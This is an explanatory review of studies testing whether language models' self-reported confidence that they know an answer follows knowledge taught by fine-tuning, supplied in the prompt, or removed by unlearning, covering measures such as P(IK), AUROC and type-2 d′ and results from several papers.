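# Whether a Language Model's Confidence Follows Knowledge That Is Added or Removed

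## How a model's confidence and knowledge are measured

Language models can report how likely they are to know an answer. Researchers can test whether these reports depend on what the model knows or on something else, such as how hard the question looks, by changing what the model knows. For example, researchers might invent the fact that Marta Quill designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery and train a model on it until the model gives her name whenever someone asks who designed the lighthouse. Because the fact is invented, it cannot have been in the model's earlier training data. The researchers then open a new conversation and ask only whether the model knows who designed the lighthouse. The accurate answer was no before the training and is yes afterward. The experiments test whether the model's answer changes too, and whether it changes for this question in particular or for every question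 about lighthouses.

A model gets most of its facts from pretraining, in which developers adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller, selected set of material. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and experimenters also use it for knowledge training, which teaches the model particular facts through questions and answers or through documents. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The material to remove is called the forget set, and the material to preserve is called the retain set. The natural standard of comparison for both knowledge training and unlearning is a never-taught model, which went through the same training without the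 facts in question.

### Measures of confidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, defined two measures of a model's confidence. P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer to a question, before it sees a proposed answer. P(True) is its estimated probability that a particular proposed answer is correct. Researchers obtain P(True) by showing the model the question, the proposed answer and the options "True" and "False", and reading off the probability of "True". Kadavath and colleagues read P(IK) from an extra output attached to the network, which needs its own training. They treat P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model. The distinction can matter a good deal for a newly taught fact, because a model that would never produce the name Marta Quill unaided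 might still recognise it. P(True) would then be high while P(IK), if accurate, stayed low.

A judgement of knowing needs no extra output. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, ask the model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies:

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The division ignores the probability of other ways of starting the reply. If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.10, the score is 0.75, even though the model would begin with some other word 60% of the time. Fu and colleagues borrow the name "feeling of knowing" from psychology and state that they do not mean a subjective experience. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, compute the same ratio from a slightly different question, "Do you know the answer to the following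 question?" They put this question and the factual one in separate conversations, because a model that had just written an answer could base its confidence on that answer.

Stated confidence is what the model writes out in words or numbers. Kadavath and colleagues also tried this, asking "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and having the model answer in percentages in steps of ten, but early experiments showed no major gain and they continued with the extra output. Anyone can collect stated confidence, even from commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden. But the reply may depend on the scale offered, which is the subject of *Rescaling confidence* (2026). Park and colleagues prefer a plain yes or no, partly because graded ratings tend to drift towards the middle of the scale.

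Answer probability is calculated without asking the model how confident it is, by multiplying together the probabilities it assigns to each token of an answer, given the question and the preceding tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Long answers therefore score lower than short ones, and some researchers correct for this by taking the geometric mean, which here is 0.71. If a correct answer can be worded in several ways, its probability is also split among them. Knowledge training on questions and answers works by raising the probability of the taught answer, so a rise in answer probability on those questions shows that the training worked, but is poor evidence that the model would also report knowing the answer.

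### Scoring what the model knows

To check any of these measures, researchers need a separate record of what the model knows, which they commonly make in one of two ways. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, and recorded the share that were correct. Fu and colleagues instead took the greedy answer, in which every token is the most probable one at that step, and marked it right or wrong.

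The greedy answer and the share of correct samples can lead to different conclusions about whether a model knows a fact. Suppose a model gives the right name 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over dozens of wrong names. Its greedy answer will probably be right, so the fact counts as known under the greedy rule. With a threshold of one half for the share of correct samples, the same fact counts as unknown. If the other 60% all went to a single wrong name, the greedy answer would be wrong and the fact would count as unknown under both measures, although the model would be right just as often as before.

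Lucky guesses inflate both scores. Kadavath and colleagues give an example, which they credit to Owain Evans, of a model that is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picks at random, it will be right about three times in four. Questions with two possible answers have the same problem, which is one reason experimenters prefer questions about names, dates and places that are hard to guess.

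A model can also hold knowledge that doesn't show up in its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this knowledge by scoring correct and plausible incorrect answers to a question, then computing the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can be the answer probability, P(True), or the output of a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. A fact that only a classifier can find may not be something the model knows in the ordinary sense. Still, the result matters especially for unlearning, because a model that has stopped giving an answer may still hold the knowledge.

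Marking answers introduces errors. A program that compares text may reject "NYC" when the answer key has "New York City". *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field for which the key lists only physics, so other correct answers are marked wrong. Wrong answers can also be marked correct. Park and colleagues found that a model scored 1.45% on a set of invented facts it had never seen, which they attributed to accidental matches with common words.

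Confidence and knowledge must be measured on the same version of the model, whatever the scoring rule. Fu and colleagues write both as functions of the model's parameters, so after an update the new confidence is compared with the new answers. They define an illusion as a judgement that the model can answer when its answer is wrong, and an omission as a judgement that it cannot when its answer would have been right. A model whose confidence did not change would produce omissions as its knowledge grew and illusions after successful unlearning.

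### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues compute it by sorting predictions by confidence into ten groups of equal size, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps.

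Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, regardless of how high that confidence is on average. A well-calibrated model can still discriminate poorly. Park and colleagues describe a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 99% confidence. Lowering every report to 80% removes nearly all of the calibration error, but the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

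The most common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If a model answers three questions correctly, with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrectly, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.3, there are six pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all five confidences could improve or worsen the calibration, but it would not change the AUROC.

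For yes-or-no replies, Park and colleagues use type-2 d′, from signal detection theory. "Type 2" marks it as a measure of how well someone judges their own answers, whereas type-1 performance is how well they answer in the first place. The formula is

type-2 d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model responded "yes, I know", and the false alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions for which it gave that response. Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose a model responds yes for 80% of the questions it answers correctly and 30% of those it answers wrongly. Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.30) is −0.52, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.37. A model that responds yes much more often, with rates of 95% and 61%, has practically the same d′. Park and colleagues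 describe a d′ of 0 as chance, 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 or more as close to perfect.

Simple agreement between "yes" and "correct" would be easier to explain, but it can favour a model that says yes to everything over one that can partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and says yes to 80% of those and 30% of the rest, its judgements agree with the correctness of its answers 79% of the time. An equally accurate model that always says yes scores 90%. Among three commercial models that Park and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement, 91%, but the lowest d′, 0.68, because it said yes to 96% of the questions. The proportion of "yes" replies that are wrong also depends on how many questions the model answers correctly. With the same rates of 80% and 30%, it is 27% for a model that answers half the questions correctly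 and 60% for one that answers a fifth correctly, so it will fall after successful teaching even if the model's judgement has not improved.

Type-2 d′ assumes that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes the more general case, where the widths may differ. Plotting the transformed hit rate against the transformed false alarm rate at every threshold then gives a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two widths. If the line has an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0.6, d′ is 1.0 when the model's false alarm rate is 50% and 1.5 when it is 10%, so a model that had only grown more cautious would seem to have improved by half. Fine-tuning can easily shift how often a model says yes, which is a reason to report AUROC as well when comparing a model before and after. Psychologists often use a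 more elaborate measure, meta-d′, which *Rescaling confidence* applies to language models. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and Park and colleagues both reject it for open questions because it assumes a choice between two answers.

### What else could produce good confidence

A model might have high AUROC because it has some access to its own knowledge, so that its confidence depends on whether it has stored the answer. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that a model trained to predict its own success could instead "be learning 'how hard is this question in general?'"

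Difficulty in this sense is a property of the question. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) describes it as relative to a population of solvers, so a question is hard if few of them get it right. A model can learn from human writing, such as quiz books and complaints about exams, that capitals are easy and the winners of minor regional elections are not. Different models also tend to get the same questions wrong. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) report that pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Someone who knew only one model's results could therefore correctly predict another's about four times in five.

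Seo and colleagues list cruder shortcuts, such as sorting questions by subject. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a predictor that does only this will appear to detect what the model knows. They propose estimating how much of a predictor's success comes from the question alone, subtracting that from the total, and treating the remainder as self-awareness. The subtraction assumes that the two contributions are additive, which they acknowledge is an approximation.

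Comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it is an unreliable test of self-knowledge, whatever the result. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that two large models predicted each other's correctness about as well as their own, and took this as a sign that models have little special self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that when a model predicts itself better than another model does, the cause may be a difference in the models' training data or built-in tendencies.

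Familiarity cues are features of a question that raise confidence without showing that the answer is known. Park and colleagues cite an experiment by Rhodes and Castel in which participants expected to remember words in large print better than words in small print, but their confidence was not meaningfully related to what they later recalled. For a language model, the equivalent would be a well-known name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal signals that respond to names a model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, and others that respond to the misspelt "Michael Joordan". When they strengthened the signal for recognised names during a question about a made-up athlete, a model that had declined to answer invented details about him.

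Unlike general difficulty, familiarity varies between models because it depends on which names each model has read. Knowledge training changes it. After training on twenty documents about the Port Ellery lighthouse, a model is familiar with the name and may say it knows when the lighthouse was last painted, even though none of the documents mentions this. Using invented facts therefore removes the familiarity that comes from pretraining, but training on them creates some new familiarity. The boundary between familiarity and genuine access is also not perfectly sharp. Fu and colleagues cite the psychologist Asher Koriat's view that people infer a feeling of knowing from whatever cues come to mind rather than reading it directly from memory. For the experiments, it matters whether a cue carries information about the specific answer or only about its subject.

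*Looking Inward* (2024) sets a stricter standard, counting a model as introspecting only if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same query, would fail to report the fact. By that standard, a "yes" about the lighthouse is weak evidence of introspection, since anyone with the training data could see that the answer appears in it many times. Experiments with taught facts mostly use a looser standard, under which confidence must follow knowledge but need not come from introspection.

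### Why untaught questions are needed

Changing a model's knowledge makes it possible to separate the effect of that knowledge on confidence from the effect of a question's difficulty. A model can learn from human text which questions are hard, but not which facts it was recently taught. The question's wording and its difficulty for everyone else stay the same before and after the training, so any change in confidence comes from the training.

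Researchers can check whether a rise in confidence follows new knowledge by also asking the model about facts left out of its training. Suppose average confidence rises from 30% to 70% on the taught facts, and from 30% to 65% on untaught, invented facts of the same kind. Only 5 points of the 40-point rise then follow the knowledge. The other 35 have some more general cause. For example, the training material may have consisted entirely of questions with firm answers, and the model may have learned to be firm, or the names may have become familiar.

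The untaught questions are a useful comparison only if they closely resemble the taught ones. Questions about real history would not show whether reading about Port Ellery had itself affected the model's confidence. The best design is to write all the invented facts in advance, using the same people, places and forms of question, and then choose at random which ones to teach. Researchers also have to confirm that accuracy rose on the taught questions and stayed low on the others. If the model can work out some untaught answers from the facts it learned, part of its added confidence on the untaught questions is justified. Likewise, in unlearning, a fall in confidence on the forget set is little evidence that confidence follows the removed knowledge if confidence on the retain set falls just as far.

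A difference between group averages is also weaker evidence than confidence that tracks knowledge item by item. Training rarely teaches every fact. If researchers train a model on 100 facts and it learns 60, it could report 60% confidence on all 100, or it could report 80% on the 60 it learned and 30% on the 40 it did not. The average is 60% in both cases, so comparing it with the average for untaught questions would give the same result. But the AUROC within the taught set is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. Pooling taught and untaught questions into a single AUROC can hide this difference, because a model whose confidence distinguishes the two groups will score well above chance even if it does not distinguish the taught facts it learned from those it did not.

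A 5-point gap in average confidence can also correspond to very different degrees of separation between taught and untaught questions. If every taught question got exactly 70% and every untaught one exactly 65%, confidence would separate the two groups perfectly. If confidence varied across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group, the same gap would give an AUROC of about 0.57, barely better than chance.

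## Comparing models with different knowledge and adding knowledge in the prompt

Researchers can test whether confidence follows knowledge without teaching a model anything new, either by comparing two models that learned from different text or by putting a missing fact in one model's prompt. Kadavath and colleagues tried both in 2022, measuring confidence as P(IK), a model's estimated probability that it knows the answer.

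### How Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues began with pretrained models of between 800 million and 52 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants. The questions came from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with short answers. If a model answered a question correctly in 20 of its 30 samples, for example, the training set contained 20 copies of that question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They attached the extra output, which gives a single probability, and fine-tuned the whole network to predict these labels from the last token of the question. The training data recorded how often the model had been right but contained no trivia answers.

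On TriviaQA questions held out of training, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. On other tasks, the AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic, 0.687 for writing Python functions and 0.606 for LAMBADA, a test of filling in a missing word in a story, where P(IK) was low for nearly every question. Training P(IK) on all of these tasks raised the LAMBADA figure to 0.853. If P(IK) detected stored knowledge directly, it should have needed less retraining for each new kind of question. The good result for arithmetic is also easy to explain by difficulty, since multiplying 33 by 849 is obviously harder than adding 4 to 33.

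### Two models pretrained on different data

To separate knowledge from difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture. One was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy of that dataset mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web text. Because the models got many of the same questions right, the comparison used only the TriviaQA test questions that just one model answered correctly. These were 650 questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right.

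| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's mean P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's mean P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. A shared measure of general difficulty would not produce this pattern, because it would make both models more confident on the same group of questions. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since each group had several hundred questions.

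A gap of about 6 points is still weak evidence of self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues describe the difference between the distributions as small, so P(IK) would separate the two groups of questions poorly. Each model's average P(IK) was below one half even on the questions that only it got right. But the gap may understate what P(IK) can detect, because many of these questions are probably borderline. If a question counts as known when more than half of the samples are correct, a question that A gets right in 16 samples and B in 14 counts as known only to A, even though a perfect P(IK) would be nearly the same for both models.

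The comparison has a more basic problem. Kadavath and colleagues trained each model's P(IK) on that model's own successes and failures, so P(IK) could have learned which subjects the model is good at without detecting whether the model had stored any particular answer.

A second experiment addresses this by swapping the training data. Kadavath and colleagues trained both models to predict A's successes, and then trained fresh copies of both to predict B's. Each pair of predictors therefore learned from the same data and differed only in the starting model. If a model has some access to its own knowledge, it should predict its own successes better than the other model does. For A's answers, the AUROC was 0.863 whether training started from A or from B. For B's answers, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. Results were similar when the test included only questions on which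 the models differed. Kadavath and colleagues called the findings "mixed but encouraging", which seems fair, since only B showed an advantage in predicting its own successes.

### Predicting another model's answers

*Generalized Correctness Models* repeated the swap with newer and larger models. In the version closest to P(IK), the predictor receives a question and a model's name, and predicts whether that model will respond correctly. The researchers fine-tuned each predictor on roughly 10,000 graded responses to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and tested it on about 3,500 more. Llama3-70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's with 78.2%.

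Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always expected it to be right would score about the same as either percentage above. AUROC doesn't reward such a predictor, so the table below reports it for the swap by Kadavath and colleagues and for three pairs from *Generalized Correctness Models*. The predictor wasn't shown an answer in any of these comparisons.

| Source | Model whose answers are predicted | AUROC when it predicts itself | AUROC when the other model predicts it |
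|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | A | 0.863 | 0.863 (B) |
| | B | 0.872 | 0.846 (A) |
| *Generalized Correctness Models* | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 (Llama3-70B) |
| | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.703 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 (Llama3.1-8B) |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.719 | 0.751 (Qwen3-8B) |

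In each of the three newer pairs, one model was better at predicting both models' correctness. The researchers conclude that a predictor's general ability matters, but not whether it is the model being predicted. The effect was larger when the predictor also saw the response. In that setting, Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's responses with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for Llama3-70B itself, presumably because a model that can answer more of the questions can grade more of another model's responses. In a test of five smaller models without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of each model's correctness.

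A difference in general ability between two models can hide a small advantage for self-prediction. Averaging the two differences between self-prediction and cross-prediction within a pair cancels this effect, because having a stronger predictor raises one difference and lowers the other by the same amount. The average is 0.013 for the swap by Kadavath and colleagues and 0.013, 0.009 and 0.005 for the newer pairs, in the order of the table. All four are positive, but an AUROC estimated from 3,500 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so they are compatible with no advantage. They do rule out a large one, at least for predictors trained in this way.

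MMLU may be a poor test of such an advantage, because many of its questions require reasoning as well as recall, and general difficulty already explains much of the variation in which answers are right. *Generalized Correctness Models* provides further evidence that the same questions are hard for different models. A predictor trained on the records of eight models was about 2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on a single model's record, even when none of the predictors was given the answers.

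### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues argue that this overlap can hide self-knowledge. If Gemma and Llama are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions, anything in Gemma's internal activity that predicts Gemma's success will also predict Llama's. Gemma's activity could then predict Llama's success as well as Llama's own activity does, even if both models had excellent access to their own knowledge.

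Small classifiers, called probes, were trained to predict whether a target model's greedy answer to a question would be correct. Their input was a model's internal activity at the end of the question, before it had produced any answer. A self-probe used the target's own activity, and an external probe used the activity of a different model given the same question. The main experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). Another external probe used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers but doesn't write answers.

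On the full test sets, the results matched those of *Generalized Correctness Models*. External probes did as well as self-probes in mathematics and, for two of the three models, on factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where the target was right and the other model wrong, or the reverse, which were around a fifth of the factual questions. They did not retrain the probes on these questions. Because one model is always right when the other is wrong, an external probe could have learned to reverse the other model's signal.

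With agreement removed, the self-probe was ahead in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was about 5% and statistically significant. The self-probe had no advantage in mathematics, and the external probes were often better on GSM1K. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. This fits the idea that the model retrieves a fact gradually as it processes the question. Whether a model can solve a mathematics problem seems to depend more on the problem itself, which any model can read.

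However, the self-probes were only slightly better than chance on the questions that could reveal self-knowledge. When Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen-3-32B to the comparison, the original three models' factual advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. They also report each advantage as a share of the distance between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score, which implies that the self-probes' AUROC was between about 0.50, which is chance, and 0.57. It stayed below 0.6 even at the best layer.

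The test may also exaggerate the size of the advantage. Suppose Gemma's activity contains a strong sign that it has found the answer. An external probe will have learned to treat this sign as evidence that Llama will be right too, which is usually correct. But on the questions where the two models disagree, Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right, so the sign now misleads the probe. Part of the gap would then come from the external probe's errors rather than from anything the self-probe detects. However, these errors arise only if Gemma's activity carries information specific to Gemma's success. The objection is therefore more a reason to lower the estimated size of the advantage than to doubt that it exists.

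The self-probe could still be detecting familiarity. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, written as "This text discusses...", and trained probes on the target model's activity as it read these sentences. Across all the factual questions, these probes kept 54% of the original probes' above-chance performance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. Much of the original probes' success may therefore have come from the names in a question rather than the particular fact it asks about. The control did not cover the disagreement questions separately, so it does not show how much of the self-probe's advantage on those questions also comes from the names.

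*Masked by Consensus* reproduces the 2025 finding on ordinary test sets, where another model predicts a model's correctness as well as the model itself does, and a predictor trained on many models' records may be better than either. But it undermines the broader conclusion that models have no special information about their own correctness, because a small amount of such information could exist and make no visible difference when models agree on most of the questions.

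### Whether the difference reaches stated confidence

A signal in a model's internal activity does not necessarily affect what the model reports. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested the reports of 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks. To test factual recall, they removed the passages from SQuAD, a reading test, and asked each model whether it could answer the questions without them. They then compared pairs of models in which one said it could answer and the other said it could not, to see whether the first was more likely to be right.

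Moran and Whiting found almost no association between paired models' relative confidence and their relative accuracy. On SQuAD, the average Kendall's τ was 0.037, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some of even this small association has a trivial explanation, since a model that knows very little and always says no will be both less confident and less accurate than its partner, without knowing anything about individual questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the association on SQuAD disappeared.

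The models mostly agreed on which questions were harder, but differed in how hard a question had to be before they stopped saying yes. On SQuAD, the average judgement of all the models predicted Claude 3 Haiku's correctness with an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.622 for Claude 3 Haiku's own judgement averaged over 20 attempts. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 0.751 and 0.731.

Mathematics appeared to be the exception, with an association that remained among models of equal accuracy. Moran and Whiting traced it to models trained to reason at length. When asked whether they could solve a problem, these models often worked it out first, so their confidence reflected an attempt at the answer. This is a general problem when recent models are asked whether they know an answer before giving it, since they may work out the answer before they reply.

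Some evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence slightly reflects whether it knows a particular fact. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared self-rated confidence with the fame of the person or thing in the question and with whether the model initially knew the fact. Among obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to fame but had a correlation of 0.134 with knowing the fact, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Across all subjects, GPT-4o's confidence correlated more strongly with fame (0.312) than with knowledge (0.211), while the two correlations were almost equal for Claude. A correlation within one model cannot rule out difficulty as the explanation, because the obscure facts that a model knows may also be the easier ones.

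A similar dispute concerns whether models can predict their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped predict that behaviour better than other models' explanations did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage, and a stronger model explained Llama better than Llama explained itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another objection, that a model may predict itself well only because no other model resembles it as closely. This objection also applies to the probes. Two models trained on different text differ in far more than the facts they know, including which names are familiar to them and how they represent a question, and comparing the models cannot control for these differences.

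### Supplying the answer in the prompt

Adding a fact to the prompt avoids that problem because the model stays the same. In one example from Kadavath and colleagues, their largest model's P(IK) was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" When they placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. The article's first sentence gives both the state and the date.

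The rise is notable because the training for P(IK) had used only questions without sources. Kadavath and colleagues repeated the test on TriviaQA, whose questions come with relevant Wikipedia articles. Average P(IK) rose there too, and it rose more with shorter articles. They suggest that the answer is easier to find in a short text. If so, P(IK) depends on how likely the model is to extract the answer, not only on whether an article is present.

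The trivia test compared a relevant article with no article, so some of the rise could come from seeing familiar words. For example, any text about rodeos might make a rodeo question seem easier. A closer comparison would use the same article with the answer removed. The tests with hints came nearer to this. They used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and P(IK) classifiers that had never trained on it.

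In one test, Kadavath and colleagues cut a worked solution short at different points. P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of it, and the rise was steadier for the classifier trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and Python than for the one trained on trivia alone. In the other test, they varied the quality of the hint. For wrong hints, they used the 52-billion-parameter model's own solutions that ended in a wrong answer. P(IK) was lower with these than with good hints, although the wrong hints partly fooled the model. Irrelevant hints, taken from other problems, reduced P(IK).

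Confidence falls when the hints are irrelevant, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any extra text raises confidence. The response to wrong hints is harder to interpret. A wrong solution that the model wrote contains the kind of mistake it tends to make, so a model that could not solve the problem might also fail to detect the error. If a wrong hint makes the model more likely to fail, an accurate P(IK) should also fall below its original level. P(IK) should therefore be compared with how often the model answers correctly given each hint, rather than with the quality of the hint.

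In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared confidence with accuracy in models that receive documents from a search system. They gave versions of Llama and Qwen with around 7 billion parameters either no documents, ten irrelevant ones, or one relevant document among nine irrelevant ones. One measure of confidence was the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed with the most common answer. They evaluated it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where 0 is perfect.

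On English questions, the Brier score was 0.127 with no documents and 0.026 with one relevant document. With only irrelevant documents it worsened to 0.192, and the models became strongly overconfident. The improvement with a relevant document may not mean that confidence got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model copies the correct answer 97% of the time and all of its samples agree, its score will be about 0.03 even though its confidence never varies. The result also depended on how confidence was measured. For one form of stated confidence, irrelevant documents helped the most, with a score of 0.139, compared with 0.208 for a relevant document and 0.445 for no documents. Zhou and colleagues left out questions that the models declined to answer, which makes the three conditions harder to compare.

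When given only irrelevant documents, the models often declined to answer questions that they had answered reliably with no documents. The knowledge was still in their parameters, but they responded according to what was in the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a related finding by Cheng and colleagues that six models disregarded the answer they had learned in training in over 60% of cases when a passage preceded the question, whether or not the passage was relevant.

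### Reading an answer and having it stored

When the article about Idaho is in the prompt, the model can use the text to judge whether it will answer correctly. The words "rodeo", "hall of fame" and "2013" appear in both the article and the question, and the state's name is near them in the article, so the model can match the two texts and copy the answer. Without the article, the prompt contains only the question, and the model has to estimate whether processing it will bring up the right name from its parameters.

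The two methods also differ in what an outsider would need to judge whether the model knows the answer. Any competent reader could see that the article in the prompt answers the question, so a model that reports high confidence has shown reading comprehension but no special access to itself. To judge whether a particular model learned the fact in training, an outsider would need more than the prompt, such as the model's training data or its record on similar questions.

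Researchers commonly call knowledge given in the prompt context knowledge and knowledge learned in training parametric knowledge, and there are signs that models handle them differently. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) treats using each as a separate task. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) gave models statements that contradicted what they had learned, and looked in their internal activity for signs of which source each answer came from.

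Kadavath and colleagues suggest that how models store long-term memories is related to how they use information in the prompt, because P(IK) responded to articles and hints without any training on them. P(IK) might, for instance, depend on whether a likely answer has formed inside the network by the end of the question, whether that answer came from the parameters or the prompt. If so, adding a fact to the parameters should raise P(IK), as adding it to the prompt does. But the rodeo example would look the same if P(IK) combined two separate skills, judging how hard a question is on its own and checking whether a text contains the answer.

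The prompt test cannot distinguish between these accounts because it changes the model's input along with its knowledge. For the invented lighthouse at Port Ellery, adding "Marta Quill designed the lighthouse" above the question would probably raise the model's confidence, and deleting the sentence would probably lower it again. Both changes in confidence would be accurate, but they could occur even in a model that cannot assess its stored knowledge. Adding the fact without changing the prompt requires changing the model's parameters.

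## Training models on real facts they did not know

Fu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether confidence follows real facts added to a model's parameters. They fine-tuned models on questions and answers from TriviaQA, then compared each updated model's yes-or-no judgement of whether it knew an answer with the answers it actually gave. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but in six of them the judgements became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

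### Seven models before and after training

AUROC can fall after knowledge training even if the model's confidence doesn't change at all. Suppose that training teaches a model some new facts and leaves every judgement exactly as it was. The newly learned questions now count as right answers, but they keep the low confidence they had when the model got them wrong. If the model forgets nothing, and the newly learned questions are a random sample of those it used to get wrong, its new AUROC will be

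(a/a′) × A + (1 − a/a′) × 0.5

where a is the accuracy before training, a′ the accuracy afterwards and A the original AUROC. Qwen2.5-7B went from 53% to 60% accuracy and started with an AUROC of 0.724, so unchanged confidence would give it 0.698. The table compares this estimate with the AUROC that Fu and colleagues measured after training.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC if confidence had not changed |
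|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.517 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.525 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.683 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.801 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.667 |

The two smallest models were close to chance before training, so their AUROC had little room to fall. Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC fell by 0.220, far more than outdated confidence would explain, so training must have disturbed its judgement. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, the result is within 0.02 of the estimate for unchanged confidence. With 1,000 test questions, the number Fu and colleagues used in other runs, a single AUROC has a standard error of around 0.015, so we would expect these two results if the models'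 judgements had mostly stayed the same. Qwen2.5-14B's AUROC rose by 0.004, and it is the only model that scored above the estimate.

The estimate is rough and probably too low. Models are likely to learn facts they already partly knew, and their confidence on those questions may have been higher than on other questions they got wrong. The results also don't separate taught questions from untaught ones, so they can't show whether a model's confidence rose on the questions it had learned to answer.

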